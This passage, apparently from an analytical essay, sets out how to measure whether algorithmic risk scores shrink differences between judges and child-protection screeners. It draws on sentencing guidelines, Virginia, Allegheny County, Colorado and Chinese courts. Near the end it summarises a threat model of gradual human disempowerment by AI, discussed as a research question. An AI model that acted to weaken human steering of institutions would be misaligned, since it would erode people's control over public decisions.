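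4. Multiply the two deviations. For decider $j$ in period $t$, in an office with $J$ deciders, the outcome is

$$q_{jt}=\frac{J}{J-1}\,(\hat\theta_{jtA}-\bar\theta_{tA})(\hat\theta_{jtB}-\bar\theta_{tB}).$$

5. Repeat the split many times, average each decider's products, and use the result as the outcome in the comparison between adopting and waiting offices.

Suppose the office grants 50% of cases in every half. A decider who grants 58% and 54% before the tool deviates from the office rate by 8 and 4 points, which gives a product of 32. After the tool, the same decider grants 53% and 51%, and the product is 3. Another decider, with rates of 46% and 52%, has a product of −8, even though a variance cannot be negative. One decider's product is almost useless as a measure of that decider, but the average across the office is an unbiased estimate of the variance between deciders. The factor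 $J/(J-1)$, which is close to 1 here, corrects for each decider being part of the office average.

Squaring each decider's deviation would be simpler, but the result would include noise, which shrinks as caseloads grow. If the tool raised caseloads only in the offices that adopted it, the comparison would count the drop in noise as an effect of the tool.

Studying the same people in both periods keeps turnover from being mistaken for an effect of the tool, but the result then describes only those who stayed. If the people who disagree most with the tool leave because of it, their departure is one of its effects on the office. A study should therefore also report the spread among everyone working in each period, since that is the spread applicants face.

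The tool reaches a whole office at once, so precision depends as much on the number of offices as on the number of deciders. Suppose two offices each have 40 deciders, who each handle 200 cases per period, and chance variation in the cases is the only source of uncertainty. If the variance falls from 23.5 to 3.5 in one office and stays at 23.5 in the other, the estimated effect of −20 has a standard error of about 11. With four such pairs of offices, the standard error would be about 5.6. Real offices also change over time for other reasons, which would increase the standard error.

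A good check is to shuffle the adoption dates among the offices and recalculate the effect each time. If four of eight offices adopt early, there are 70 possible allocations, so the strongest possible result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. This check assumes that the institution was equally likely to choose any allocation, so it's most convincing if a lottery set the dates. If managers sent the tool to the least consistent offices first, the spread there might have fallen anyway.

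### Whether the same people stay strict

The spread in leniency among judges can stay the same even if the lenient judges are no longer the same people. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a harsh judge and a lenient judge who swap roles. Both judges have changed, but a defendant faces the same disparity before being assigned to one of them.

The covariance between deciders' effects before and after adoption reveals this. Let $u_j$ be a decider's true effect before the tool and $u_j'$ the effect after it. The covariance is estimated by

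$$C=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_j(\hat\theta_{j,\text{before}}-\bar\theta_{\text{before}})(\hat\theta_{j,\text{after}}-\bar\theta_{\text{after}}).$$

Splitting is unnecessary because the two periods contain different cases. The average squared change in a decider's position is $\sigma^2_{\text{before}}+\sigma^2_{\text{after}}-2C$. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points in both periods, so each variance is 25.

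| Covariance C | What happened to the deciders | Typical change in a decider's position |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Everyone kept the same position | 0 points |
| 0 | Past leniency no longer predicts present leniency | 7.1 points |
| −25 | The strict and the lenient swapped places | 10 points |

When the spread falls, C shows whether the old differences survive in a smaller form. In the office with 40 deciders, suppose C is 9. Dividing 9 by the earlier variance of 23.5 gives 0.38, so someone who used to be 10 points more lenient than average would now be about 4 points more lenient. The correlation between the true effects is 9/√(23.5 × 3.5), or nearly 1, so the tool would have shrunk the differences without reordering the people. With 200 cases per decider in each period, C has a standard error of about 3.6. The office could therefore be fairly confident that some of the old ranking had survived,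 but could not tell how much.

People's standards also drift without any software, so the offices still waiting for the algorithm again serve as the comparison. In a rollout study, the outcome for each decider is the product of their deviations before and after the rollout date. The covariance of these deviations in the waiting offices, measured over the same dates, shows how much the order of deciders normally changes.

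### The federal sentencing guidelines as a precedent

The US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, came close to this experiment, with a printed table in place of an algorithm. The guidelines score the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, and the two scores together determine one of 258 boxes in a grid. Each box sets a sentencing range whose top is at most 25% above its bottom. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons.

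Anderson and colleagues compared judges within the same district office, where cases are assigned at random, and kept the same judges in both periods. They counted dismissed and acquitted defendants as sentences of zero, because courts randomly assign all cases, not only those that end in conviction. Their model treats each judge's effect as a random variable and estimates the variance of these effects, so sampling noise doesn't inflate the estimate. It also allows a judge's effects to be correlated over time.

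The expected gap between two typical judges in average sentence length fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The relative gap fell by about a third, but the gap in months fell by only a fifth because sentences had become longer. Dividing the months by the percentages gives an average sentence of about 29 months before the guidelines and 35 after. Anderson and colleagues prefer the relative measure, since multiplying every sentence by the same number shouldn't count as a change in disparity. A defendant who wants to know how much the assigned judge could affect the sentence would reasonably look at the gap in months.

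Anderson and colleagues also warn against the common practice of comparing significance tests from before and after a reform. A researcher who finds significant differences between judges before the reform and none after it may conclude that the reform worked, when the later sample was merely smaller. F statistics have the same weakness because they rise with the number of cases per judge. Anderson and colleagues made this criticism of an unpublished 1998 version of another study of the federal sentencing guidelines, later published as *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999). That study compared records from 1984 and 1985 with later data from the US Sentencing Commission.

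Anderson and colleagues avoided turnover and noise, but they had no later adopters to compare against because the guidelines applied across the country at once. Congress was also passing mandatory minimum sentences from the mid-1980s, which could have narrowed the gap between judges too. The study didn't measure parole, which may have evened out some of the differences in time actually served before the reform. It also didn't measure prosecutors' choices. Two prosecutors could charge the same conduct differently, so that one defendant faced a minimum of ten years and another five, and random assignment of judges can't detect that difference.

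The Supreme Court partly reversed the reform in *United States v. Booker*, a 2005 decision that made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges to study sentencing after the decision. The 2013 version of the study, which relies on random assignment, reports that disparities between judges had doubled since *Booker*.

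A gap that narrows when a rule becomes binding and widens when it becomes advisory is better evidence than either change alone, because a single coincidence can't easily explain both. But these are still national before-and-after comparisons. Two more Supreme Court decisions in 2007 gave judges even more freedom, so the effect of *Booker* alone is hard to isolate, and many of the judges had changed since the 1980s. Some legal scholars also argue that the guidelines did not reduce disparity, and that which judge a defendant was assigned mattered as much under them as before.

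The precedent suggests that how binding advice is matters as well as its content, because judges had much the same grid to consult before and after 2005.

### Algorithms in Virginia and Kentucky

When a whole state adopts a tool at once, cases the tool doesn't cover can replace late-adopting offices as the comparison group. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing nonviolent and sex offenders in the early 2000s.

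The score clearly influenced judges. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation to avoid prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But the net effect on incarceration was a precisely estimated zero, because sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones. Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion.

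Judges also responded to different degrees. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump at the cut-off for individual judges and picked out the courts where it was largest. Racial disparities rose in those courts after adoption, although there was no evidence of a statewide rise. Because each judge had few defendants near the cut-off, some courts will have ended up in the most responsive group by chance.

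The average effect of zero doesn't show whether the spread between judges changed. Virginia's records could help answer this, because the same judges sentenced both eligible and ineligible defendants. A researcher could calculate each judge's product of half-sample deviations separately for the two kinds of case, and test whether the variance between judges changed more for eligible defendants. This would require that each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and that judges heard enough cases of both kinds.

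Kentucky's 2011 bail law also applied to every county at once, so Albright used high-risk defendants as the comparison. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the law, published in 2018, reported that judges changed how they set bail and then gradually returned to their old habits. An evaluation covering only the first few months would have overstated the lasting effect.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

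*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) came closer to comparing individual decision-makers before and after a tool was introduced. It studied Allegheny County's child protection hotline. Before the hotline adopted a risk score, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterward.

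To see whether workers had become more consistent, Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated this racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals in each period. The variance of the gaps across screeners was 4.7 times as large before the tool as after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance by a standard test.

However, the analysis used the raw gaps, which contain a lot of noise. If a screener handles ten referrals for each group and screens in half of them, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 22 points. If no screener treated the groups differently and each handled 30 referrals before the tool and 140 after it, chance would produce a variance ratio of about 4.7. The screeners also don't appear to have received referrals at random. They may well have become more consistent, but the ratio can't establish this without a correction for noise.

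Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool.

### Morning and afternoon teams

Haim and Vaithianathan studied the county in the western United States whose screening teams meet in morning and afternoon sessions. Each team has a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers and discusses up to four referrals an hour. In December 2021 the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history and not on the current allegation. Because of a technical limitation, the case management system could show the score only in the morning.

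Haim and Vaithianathan give the equation for a difference-in-differences design that would compare the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon, but they acknowledge that they could not implement it. The timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions before the tool arrived. The afternoon teams otherwise look like an ideal comparison group, since they work in the same office under the same policies.

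After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. Without session labels for the earlier period, nobody can tell whether the tool caused any of that 11-point difference. The regressions point the other way and associate access to the score with a screen-in rate 5.8 points lower among the lowest-risk referrals (standard error 1.9). Adjusting for the supervisor, date and referral details reduced the estimate to 3.7 points (standard error 2.3), which could easily be due to chance.

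Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded, but they give no separate estimates by period, so the speed and size of the decline are unknown. Use of the tool seems to have grown while its effects shrank. They suggest that screeners had either absorbed what they learned from the score or stopped paying attention to it, and that the score may have become less accurate.

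The paper concludes that such tools can reduce inconsistent decisions. Its main evidence is that decisions came to match the predicted risk more closely, which is different from a smaller spread between supervisors. The appendix on supervisors' tendencies consists of a single plot of the variation between them. Neither Haim and Vaithianathan nor Rittenhouse and colleagues report the noise-corrected spread between decision-makers before and after adoption.

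### A rough spread from a published regression

The regressions do allow a rough calculation of how much the lead supervisor mattered. In a sample of 6,845 referrals, a model with the tool's use and the risk category had an adjusted R² of 0.027. Adding an indicator for each supervisor raised it to 0.066. Adjusted R² already allows for the fit that extra indicators gain by chance, so the increase of 0.039 estimates the supervisors' share of the variance. With about half of the referrals screened in, a single decision has a variance of about 0.25. Therefore

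$$\sigma\approx\sqrt{0.039\times0.25}\approx0.099,$$

or about 10 percentage points. If chance had assigned the referrals, two randomly drawn supervisors would differ by about 11 points in how often their teams screened in comparable referrals.

One reason to distrust this figure is that neither staff nor referrals were randomly assigned to sessions. If every lead supervisor had always worked the same session, the 11-point gap between sessions alone could produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Supervisors who worked in different months or received different kinds of allegation would also appear to differ.

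The noise correction may be too small as well. It assumes decisions are independent, but a team decides several referrals in one meeting, and siblings on one referral share a decision. With about 160 rows per supervisor, the correct estimate would be about 8.5 points if decisions came in groups of three with identical outcomes. On the other hand, when records listed several possible lead supervisors, Haim and Vaithianathan picked one at random, which would blur real differences between supervisors.

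In a wider sample of 22,792 referrals, supervisor indicators raised the adjusted R² only from 0.015 to 0.030, which implies a spread of about 6 points. The supervisors probably did differ, but the estimated size of the difference depends heavily on which referrals the researcher counts. Neither figure shows whether the tool changed the spread. With reliable session labels, the county could calculate the spread separately for mornings and afternoons, before and after December 2021, using only supervisors who led both kinds of session.

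### Learning over repeated exposure

Rollout effects often change with time. Virginia's judges used the scores less over the years, Kentucky's drifted back toward their earlier habits, and the effect in the western county faded. In Allegheny County, the overall racial gap in screening fell sharply when the tool arrived and then partly rebounded. The reduction lasted among the highest-risk referrals, which only a supervisor can screen out. A default like this may plausibly keep affecting decisions after people pay less attention to a score, but high-risk referrals differ from the rest in other ways too.

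Spillover into cases without advice can also distort a rollout comparison. Suppose the score initially lowers the morning teams' screen-in rate for low-risk referrals by 6 points. After a year, the same staff have learned which families score low and apply this in the afternoon, when they don't see the score, and the afternoon rate falls by 4 points. The difference between the sessions shrinks from 6 points to 2, and a researcher would think the effect was fading, although the tool now influences afternoon decisions too.

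*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. It defines four effects that a trial should separate. The immediate effect compares people getting the advice for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have had it all along with people getting it for the first time. These two effects add up to the global effect, which compares people who have had the advice all along with people who have never had it. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice with people who have never had it.

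Wang and Baiocchi apply these definitions to the quality of outcomes, but one can make the same comparisons for the spread using the products of half-sample deviations. Suppose a lottery divides deciders into four groups with the following corrected variances in the third year.

| Group | Variance in year 3 (squared points) | Difference from the group that never had advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the advice | 24 | |
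| Gets it for the first time in year 3 | 16 | −8 (immediate effect) |
| Has had it since year 1 | 8 | −16 (global effect) |
| Had it in years 1 and 2, then lost it | 14 | −10 (skilling effect) |

The habituation effect is 8 − 16, or another −8. The last row shows that the deciders remain closer together even without the advice, perhaps because they have learned to weigh the same facts. Wang and Baiocchi define a positive skilling effect as better decisions and a negative one as worse decisions. A smaller variance doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse, so the office would need data on outcomes to tell learning from lost skill.

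Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people start receiving the advice at staggered dates, others lose it at staggered dates, and two further groups always or never have it. An ordinary rollout has only the staggered starts. With five periods, the full design has ten groups, and each would need enough decision-makers to estimate a variance, so a few large groups like those in the table are more realistic for measuring the spread. They acknowledge that even for average outcomes, their design estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple comparison of people who always have the advice with people who never do.

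An ordinary rollout can still isolate part of the habituation effect, because on any date a researcher can compare offices that adopted the algorithm long ago with offices that have just adopted it. The comparison requires both groups to have responded similarly at first, which the researcher can check by comparing the new adopters with the early adopters in their first months.

All of this also assumes that the algorithm stays the same. If the vendor updates it during the rollout, a change in the deciders' behaviour may be a response to different scores. Allegheny County's tool went through several versions, so Rittenhouse and colleagues recalculated the scores with a single version and used them to classify referrals from both periods. Other rollout studies can do the same if the institution keeps each version of the model and its input data. They also need a record of the scores that deciders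 saw, because those are the scores they responded to.

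## What a smaller spread between deciders does and does not show

The spread between deciders can fall without people mattering less to the decisions. Suppose an office has removed sampling noise from its figures, followed the same staff before and after a tool arrived, compared itself with offices still waiting for the tool, and found a real fall in the spread. This shows that the software now makes the decisions and the people matter less only if three conditions hold: the fall came from the staff rather than the cases they received, the staff converged because they deferred to the software's advice, and nothing they all do alike counts as human influence.

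### Three offices with the same fall

Three hypothetical hotline offices each have 40 caseworkers who receive reports by lottery. In all three, the corrected spread in screen-in rates falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1.9 after the office adopts the software.

Caseworkers in the deferring office read the score and do what it suggests.

In the informed office, caseworkers used to search a family's records in a few minutes, and each noticed different things. The score now gives them all the same summary of the family's past, which leaves more time for the caller's account. They still make up their own minds but agree more often because they know the same facts.

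Caseworkers in the correcting office follow the score on ordinary reports. They also know that the software has no records on families who have just moved to the county and gives them low scores. These families account for 15% of reports. The software alone would screen them all out, but every caseworker screens in about two thirds of them. Because they all do so equally often, these corrections add almost nothing to the spread between caseworkers. Swapping one caseworker for another would change hardly any decisions, but letting the software decide alone would leave about 10% of reported families without an investigation they now get.

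The spread can't tell these offices apart, but other evidence can.

| Evidence | Deferring office | Informed office | Correcting office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random reports with the score hidden | Old differences between caseworkers return | Old differences return, and caseworkers miss more children in danger | Old differences return on ordinary reports, but caseworkers still screen in two thirds of new arrivals |
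| Decisions when the score is deliberately wrong | Follow the wrong score even if the file contradicts it | Follow it only when the file and the call offer little else | Follow it on ordinary reports, ignore it for new arrivals |
| Final decisions compared with the software's own | Nearly identical | Differ where the call adds something the score lacks | Differ in 10% of reports, nearly all of them new arrivals |
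| Later injuries to children | About as many as with the software alone | Fewer than with the caseworkers alone or the software alone | Fewer than with the software alone, mainly among new arrivals |

Hiding the score is the easiest of these tests to run, but it removes both the suggestion and the facts behind it, so it can't separate deference from better information. Showing caseworkers a wrong score separates them, because only a caseworker who weighs the score against other evidence will discount it when the two conflict. The test has to include reports where the file clearly contradicts the score, since even a careful caseworker will follow a wrong score if nothing else is known about the family.

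### What staff do when the score is wrong

Showing false scores on live reports could harm children. An office can use closed cases instead, or show one of two similarly accurate scores at random, as in the university admissions experiment. Accidents occasionally make a test possible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a fault that made Allegheny County's hotline tool display some scores that were too low and others that were too high. The researchers note that nobody could ethically have run such a trial on purpose.

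The staff did take the tool into account. The office screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool arrived, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that scored high enough to fall under the rule that only a supervisor could screen them out. Yet within this high-risk group, staff were about equally likely to screen a referral in whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

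Staff corrected scores that were too high much less than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66% of the referrals the tool flagged for the supervisor rule, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount those that were too high but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences.

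Comparing deciders with one another reveals very little of a response they all share. When Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior, junior and temporary workers in Allegheny County, all three groups corrected the low scores by nearly the same amount, so the spread between the groups would have reflected almost none of that correction.

The evidence that staff deliberately corrected wrong scores is imperfect. The researchers recalculated the true scores later, after a few inputs had changed for ordinary reasons, such as the county naming a different suspected abuser. Some apparent corrections may therefore reflect facts that staff heard on the phone before those facts were entered in the database. Staff could also have made the right decision from the call and the family's records without noticing that the score was wrong, but they influenced the outcome either way.

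### How borderline cases affect the spread

The spread also depends on how many cases are close enough to the line for the choice of decider to matter. Suppose each decider says yes to every case whose strength exceeds a personal threshold. Let τ be the standard deviation of the thresholds and g the share of cases per point of strength near the average threshold. Raising a threshold by one point then lowers that decider's rate by about g, so

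$$\sigma\approx g\times\tau.$$

If caseworkers' thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 point on the hotline's 20-point scale, and 5% of reports fall at each score, the spread between caseworkers is about 5 percentage points. If the mix of reports changes so that only 2% fall at each score near the threshold, the spread is about 2 percentage points, even though every caseworker applies the same standard as before.

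A real loss of influence may not reduce the spread between deciders if the share of borderline cases grows at the same time. Suppose the hotline's official cut-off is a score of 11, and caseworkers A and B each shift it according to their own views. In the first year with the tool, A screens in reports that score 13 or more, and B screens in those that score 9 or more. By the third year they give their own views half as much weight, so A's cut-off is 12 and B's is 10. Over the same period, schools and police have started to report more borderline families because they expect the score to sort them.

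| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A's cut-off | 13 | 12 |
| B's cut-off | 9 | 10 |
| Scores on which A and B decide differently | 9, 10, 11 and 12 | 10 and 11 |
| Share of reports at each of those scores | 5% | 10% |
| A screens in | 40% | 40% |
| B screens in | 60% | 60% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |

In year 3, each caseworker moves the cut-off half as far as in year 1, but the gap between caseworkers is the same because the mix of reports has changed. With the year 1 mix, the gap in year 3 would be 10 points. The gap still correctly measures what a family faces, since one report in five depends on who picks it up, but it is misleading as a measure of how much weight caseworkers give their own judgement.

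Weighting the scores equally in both years, which corrects for any change in the mix of cases, would reveal this. A researcher can also compare the scores at which each caseworker's rate passes 50%. The distance between A and B on this measure would shrink from 4 points to 2. This comparison is unreliable for a caseworker whose rate barely rises with the score, because a small error in the rate moves the crossing point a long way.

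Better information can also reduce the number of borderline cases. Grimon and Mills describe this with a simple model in which a worker sees a noisy signal m of a child's true risk r. The worker's best estimate of the risk is

$$E[r\mid m]=(1-\gamma)\alpha+\gamma m,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\text{variance of true risk}}{\text{variance of true risk}+\text{variance of noise}},$$

where α is the average risk. When the signal is mostly noise, γ is small, every estimate stays close to the average, and many children look alike. A clearer signal moves the estimates apart.

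If advice raises γ from 0.5 to 0.8, the standard deviation of the estimates rises by 26%. An office that keeps investigating the same share of families then has 21% fewer families at each point near its threshold. The spread between deciders therefore also falls by 21%, even though none of them has changed their standards or deferred to the score.

In the model, caseworkers can also come to agree more often without any change in the spread. Suppose two caseworkers are equally strict, each investigates half of all reports, and their noise is unrelated. They disagree on a third of reports when γ is 0.5 and on a fifth when γ is 0.8, but the spread is zero in both cases because their investigation rates are equal. Measuring this improvement requires two independent decisions on the same report.

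### Better outcomes without closer adherence

The Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial partly resembles the informed office. The score there summarised a family's history with child protection and left out the new allegation. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

A measure of adherence would show almost no effect from the tool. Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. But children had fewer injury-related hospital visits when teams could see the score. The January 2025 version of the paper estimates a 29% drop, or 0.06 visits per child from an average of 0.21, with a standard error of 0.024.

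The gain seems to come from choosing better among children with similar scores. When the teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they were sent to see, compared with 6% when the teams had no score (the difference has a standard error of 2 points). Children the teams screened out also suffered less harm later when the score was available, although this difference is a little under two standard errors from zero. Custody, siblings and recent changes appeared slightly more often in the meeting notes when the teams had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the past summarised in the score, the teams paid more attention to new information in the call.

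They also compared the teams with an algorithm that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Nobody knows what would have happened to the children on whom the two disagreed, so they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. They assumed that no child would have come to harm if the algorithm had skipped an investigation that a team ordered, and they tried a range of benefits for the investigations the algorithm would have added. For realistic benefits, the teams with access to the score did better than the algorithm's best case, but the difference was within the margin of error.

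The results on injuries come from 3,431 children referred in the first year. The researchers chose this subset after registering their plan, but they report similar results for the full sample. The overall index of harm fell by 0.061 standard deviations (standard error 0.030), so the evidence of a benefit is moderate. The trial provides no evidence on the spread between deciders, because each team had to reach a unanimous decision. But it shows that the advice can change which children get help without bringing decisions closer to the score.

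### When differences persist

If the spread stays wide after a tool arrives, the staff still influence outcomes, but their influence may have no merit. Suppose one caseworker investigates every family whose surname begins with A, B or C, whatever the report contains. If a fifth of families have such names and the caseworker would otherwise have investigated half of them, this habit raises their screen-in rate by 10 percentage points. The spread would include these 10 points just as it would if they came from listening to callers more carefully.

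A decision-maker's habits can be unrelated to the case. Patent examiners who start in a permissive period tend to stay permissive, for reasons unrelated to the inventions they examine. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied influenced many outcomes but would have done better by following the algorithm.

Departures from advice can follow a consistent pattern and still be hard to defend. *Man and machine* reports that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether Virginia's judges departed from the risk tool. Age and employment may be legitimate grounds for leniency, but marital status is harder to justify, and race is not a legitimate ground. The review also describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but their remaining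 influence still made the predictions worse than the algorithm's.

Three checks can help an office tell judgement from habit. It can test whether a caseworker's departures from the score lead to better results than following it would have. It can give the same caseworker a disguised copy of an old case and see whether the answer changes. It can also check whether the departures are concentrated in cases where the file or the call contains something relevant that the score omits. The departures in the correcting office would pass all three, while the surname rule would pass only the second, because it gives the same answer every time.

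### Uniformity as the aim in Chinese courts

In China, reducing differences between judges is official policy. In June 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that requires judges in certain circumstances to search for similar past cases and refer to them in their judgments (China Justice Observer, 2020). Two of the court's judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, defended the system by pointing to public complaints of "different judgments for the same case" (China Justice Observer, 2020). The complaints have some basis. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study that trained models on criminal sentences from different Chinese regions and found significant inconsistency between them.

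Software supplies the cases and also enforces the policy. The Diplomat (2019) describes an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts developed, mainly for criminal sentencing. If a judgment differs significantly from those in similar cases, the system alerts the judge's superiors. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* reports that judges must now justify departures to the court's leadership before they can proceed, and that court authorities often define which cases count as similar. Judges in one Jiangsu court called the result "multiple-choice justice".

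Supporters cite speed as well as fairness. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, cites an official report claiming that AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied Shanghai's "206" system, which recommends sentences using similar cases and more than 50 facts about the case. Prosecutors finished cases 23% faster with the system, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6% of those they recommended without it.

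The acceptance rate may be higher because the recommendations were better or because prosecutors used the system mostly on simpler cases. Judges can use the system too, so some of the agreement may arise because judges and prosecutors consulted the same software. In that case, a judge's acceptance is a weaker check on the prosecutor than it used to be.

Wu and Lin found that the tool increased consistency, but that prosecutors who had seen the recommended sentence struggled to depart from it, even when the facts warranted a different one. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports an experiment in which law students who saw harsher reference cases gave significantly harsher sentences, while lighter reference cases had no significant effect. If judges respond the same way, a system that shows everyone the same past cases could make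 sentences both more uniform and harsher. The spread would reflect only the first change, so a court should always report the average sentence as well.

If a court assigns its cases by chance, a smaller spread between judges would show that the policy had achieved its aim of making sentences depend less on the judge. It would not show whether judges were persuaded by the similar cases or wanted to avoid an alert. Counting the alerts would not show this either. Luo describes judges who start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it, so few of their drafts would trigger an alert.

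Wu and Lin propose requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the system. If the court recorded those opinions, it could calculate the spread for both the first opinions and the final judgments. A wide spread that vanished after the system's advice would show that the advice had brought the judges into agreement. If the first opinions already agreed, the judges either shared a standard or had learned what the system would recommend. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Comparing the first opinions with the final judgments would help test whether the system stays within that limit.

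### Is less variation better?

Lawyers have long disagreed about how much judges' decisions should vary. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, describes the tension between rules, which make outcomes consistent and predictable, and discretionary standards, which let a judge fit the outcome to the case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are closer to the side of rules. They treat unwanted variation as a defect in itself, because people with the same claim should receive the same answer.

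If the spread in caseworkers' rates falls from 4.8 to 1.9 points, the expected gap between two caseworkers drawn at random falls by about 60%, and a family's chances depend less on which caseworker it gets. This makes treatment more equal, even in the office where caseworkers defer to the AI. But this improvement covers only differences in overall leniency, and caseworkers with equal rates may still disagree about individual cases.

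Others worry that uniform advice produces uniform mistakes. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiters or on software that ranks candidates more accurately but gives both firms the same ranking.

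Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time. (The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that the theorem covers.) If both firms use their own recruiters, each hires a candidate worth 6.21 on average. If only one firm switches to the software, its average rises to 6.38. The other firm then averages 6.14 if it keeps its recruiters and 6.18 if it switches, so it switches too. Both firms now average 6.18, less than the 6.21 they averaged with their own recruiters.

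The loss arises because the second firm no longer gets an independent opinion. If the software wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. Two separate recruiters would be less likely to make the same mistake.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this the most serious objection to monoculture and reject several others. One is the common fear that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, although they may be different people. Monoculture does lose information, but they argue that a single algorithm that combines many different ones could avoid this, if firms can build one in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market and suggests that monoculture doesn't pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

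Caseworkers at a hotline don't compete for the same families, so the hiring result doesn't carry over directly. Shared mistakes still matter because children are often referred again, as 42% were in the Colorado trial before it ended. Suppose each caseworker misses 20% of children in danger, and the misses are unrelated. Of those referred twice, 4% would be missed both times. If everyone instead follows software that misses only 10%, but always the same children, 10% would be missed both times. That is more than twice as many, even though the software makes half as many of these mistakes on a single report. In practice the difference would be smaller, since caseworkers' mistakes overlap and an earlier referral usually changes the score.

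A smaller spread between caseworkers is weak evidence that they are making the same mistakes. If two caseworkers each miss 20% of children in danger, there is no spread between them, whether they miss the same children or different ones. To measure shared mistakes, an office needs two caseworkers to decide each report in a sample independently, and later outcomes to show which children both missed.

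A broader concern is that people could lose control of their institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any sudden takeover by AI. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, people lose the leverage that makes their steering effective. Competition adds pressure, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that doesn't. Change in one system then weakens people's influence over the others, until the loss becomes practically irreversible.

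Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, and say that similar arguments could be made about law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate the degree of disempowerment. The spread measures a small part of it, which is whether public decisions still depend on which official makes them. An agency could publish the spread every year and treat a fall towards zero as a reason to run the other tests. The fall alone would not indicate a loss of control, because the spread would be the same in the informed and correcting offices as in the deferring one.

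Control can also pass from one group of people to another. The federal sentencing guidelines narrowed the differences between American judges in the 1980s without any AI, and the influence that judges lost went to the people who wrote and enforced the guidelines. In China, some of the influence that judges lose goes to the court authorities who decide which cases count as similar. The spread between judges doesn't measure the influence of rule-makers, because their rules apply to every judge. An agency can look for that influence by changing a rule, such as by moving the cut-off from 11 to 12, and checking whether decisions change as intended.

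Whether the loss could be reversed depends on what the staff can still do without the software. The office can gather evidence of this by hiding the score on a random set of reports every year. If outcomes on those reports get worse from year to year while the mix of cases stays the same, the staff are losing the ability to take over the work again.

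## Assigning reviewers at random on purpose

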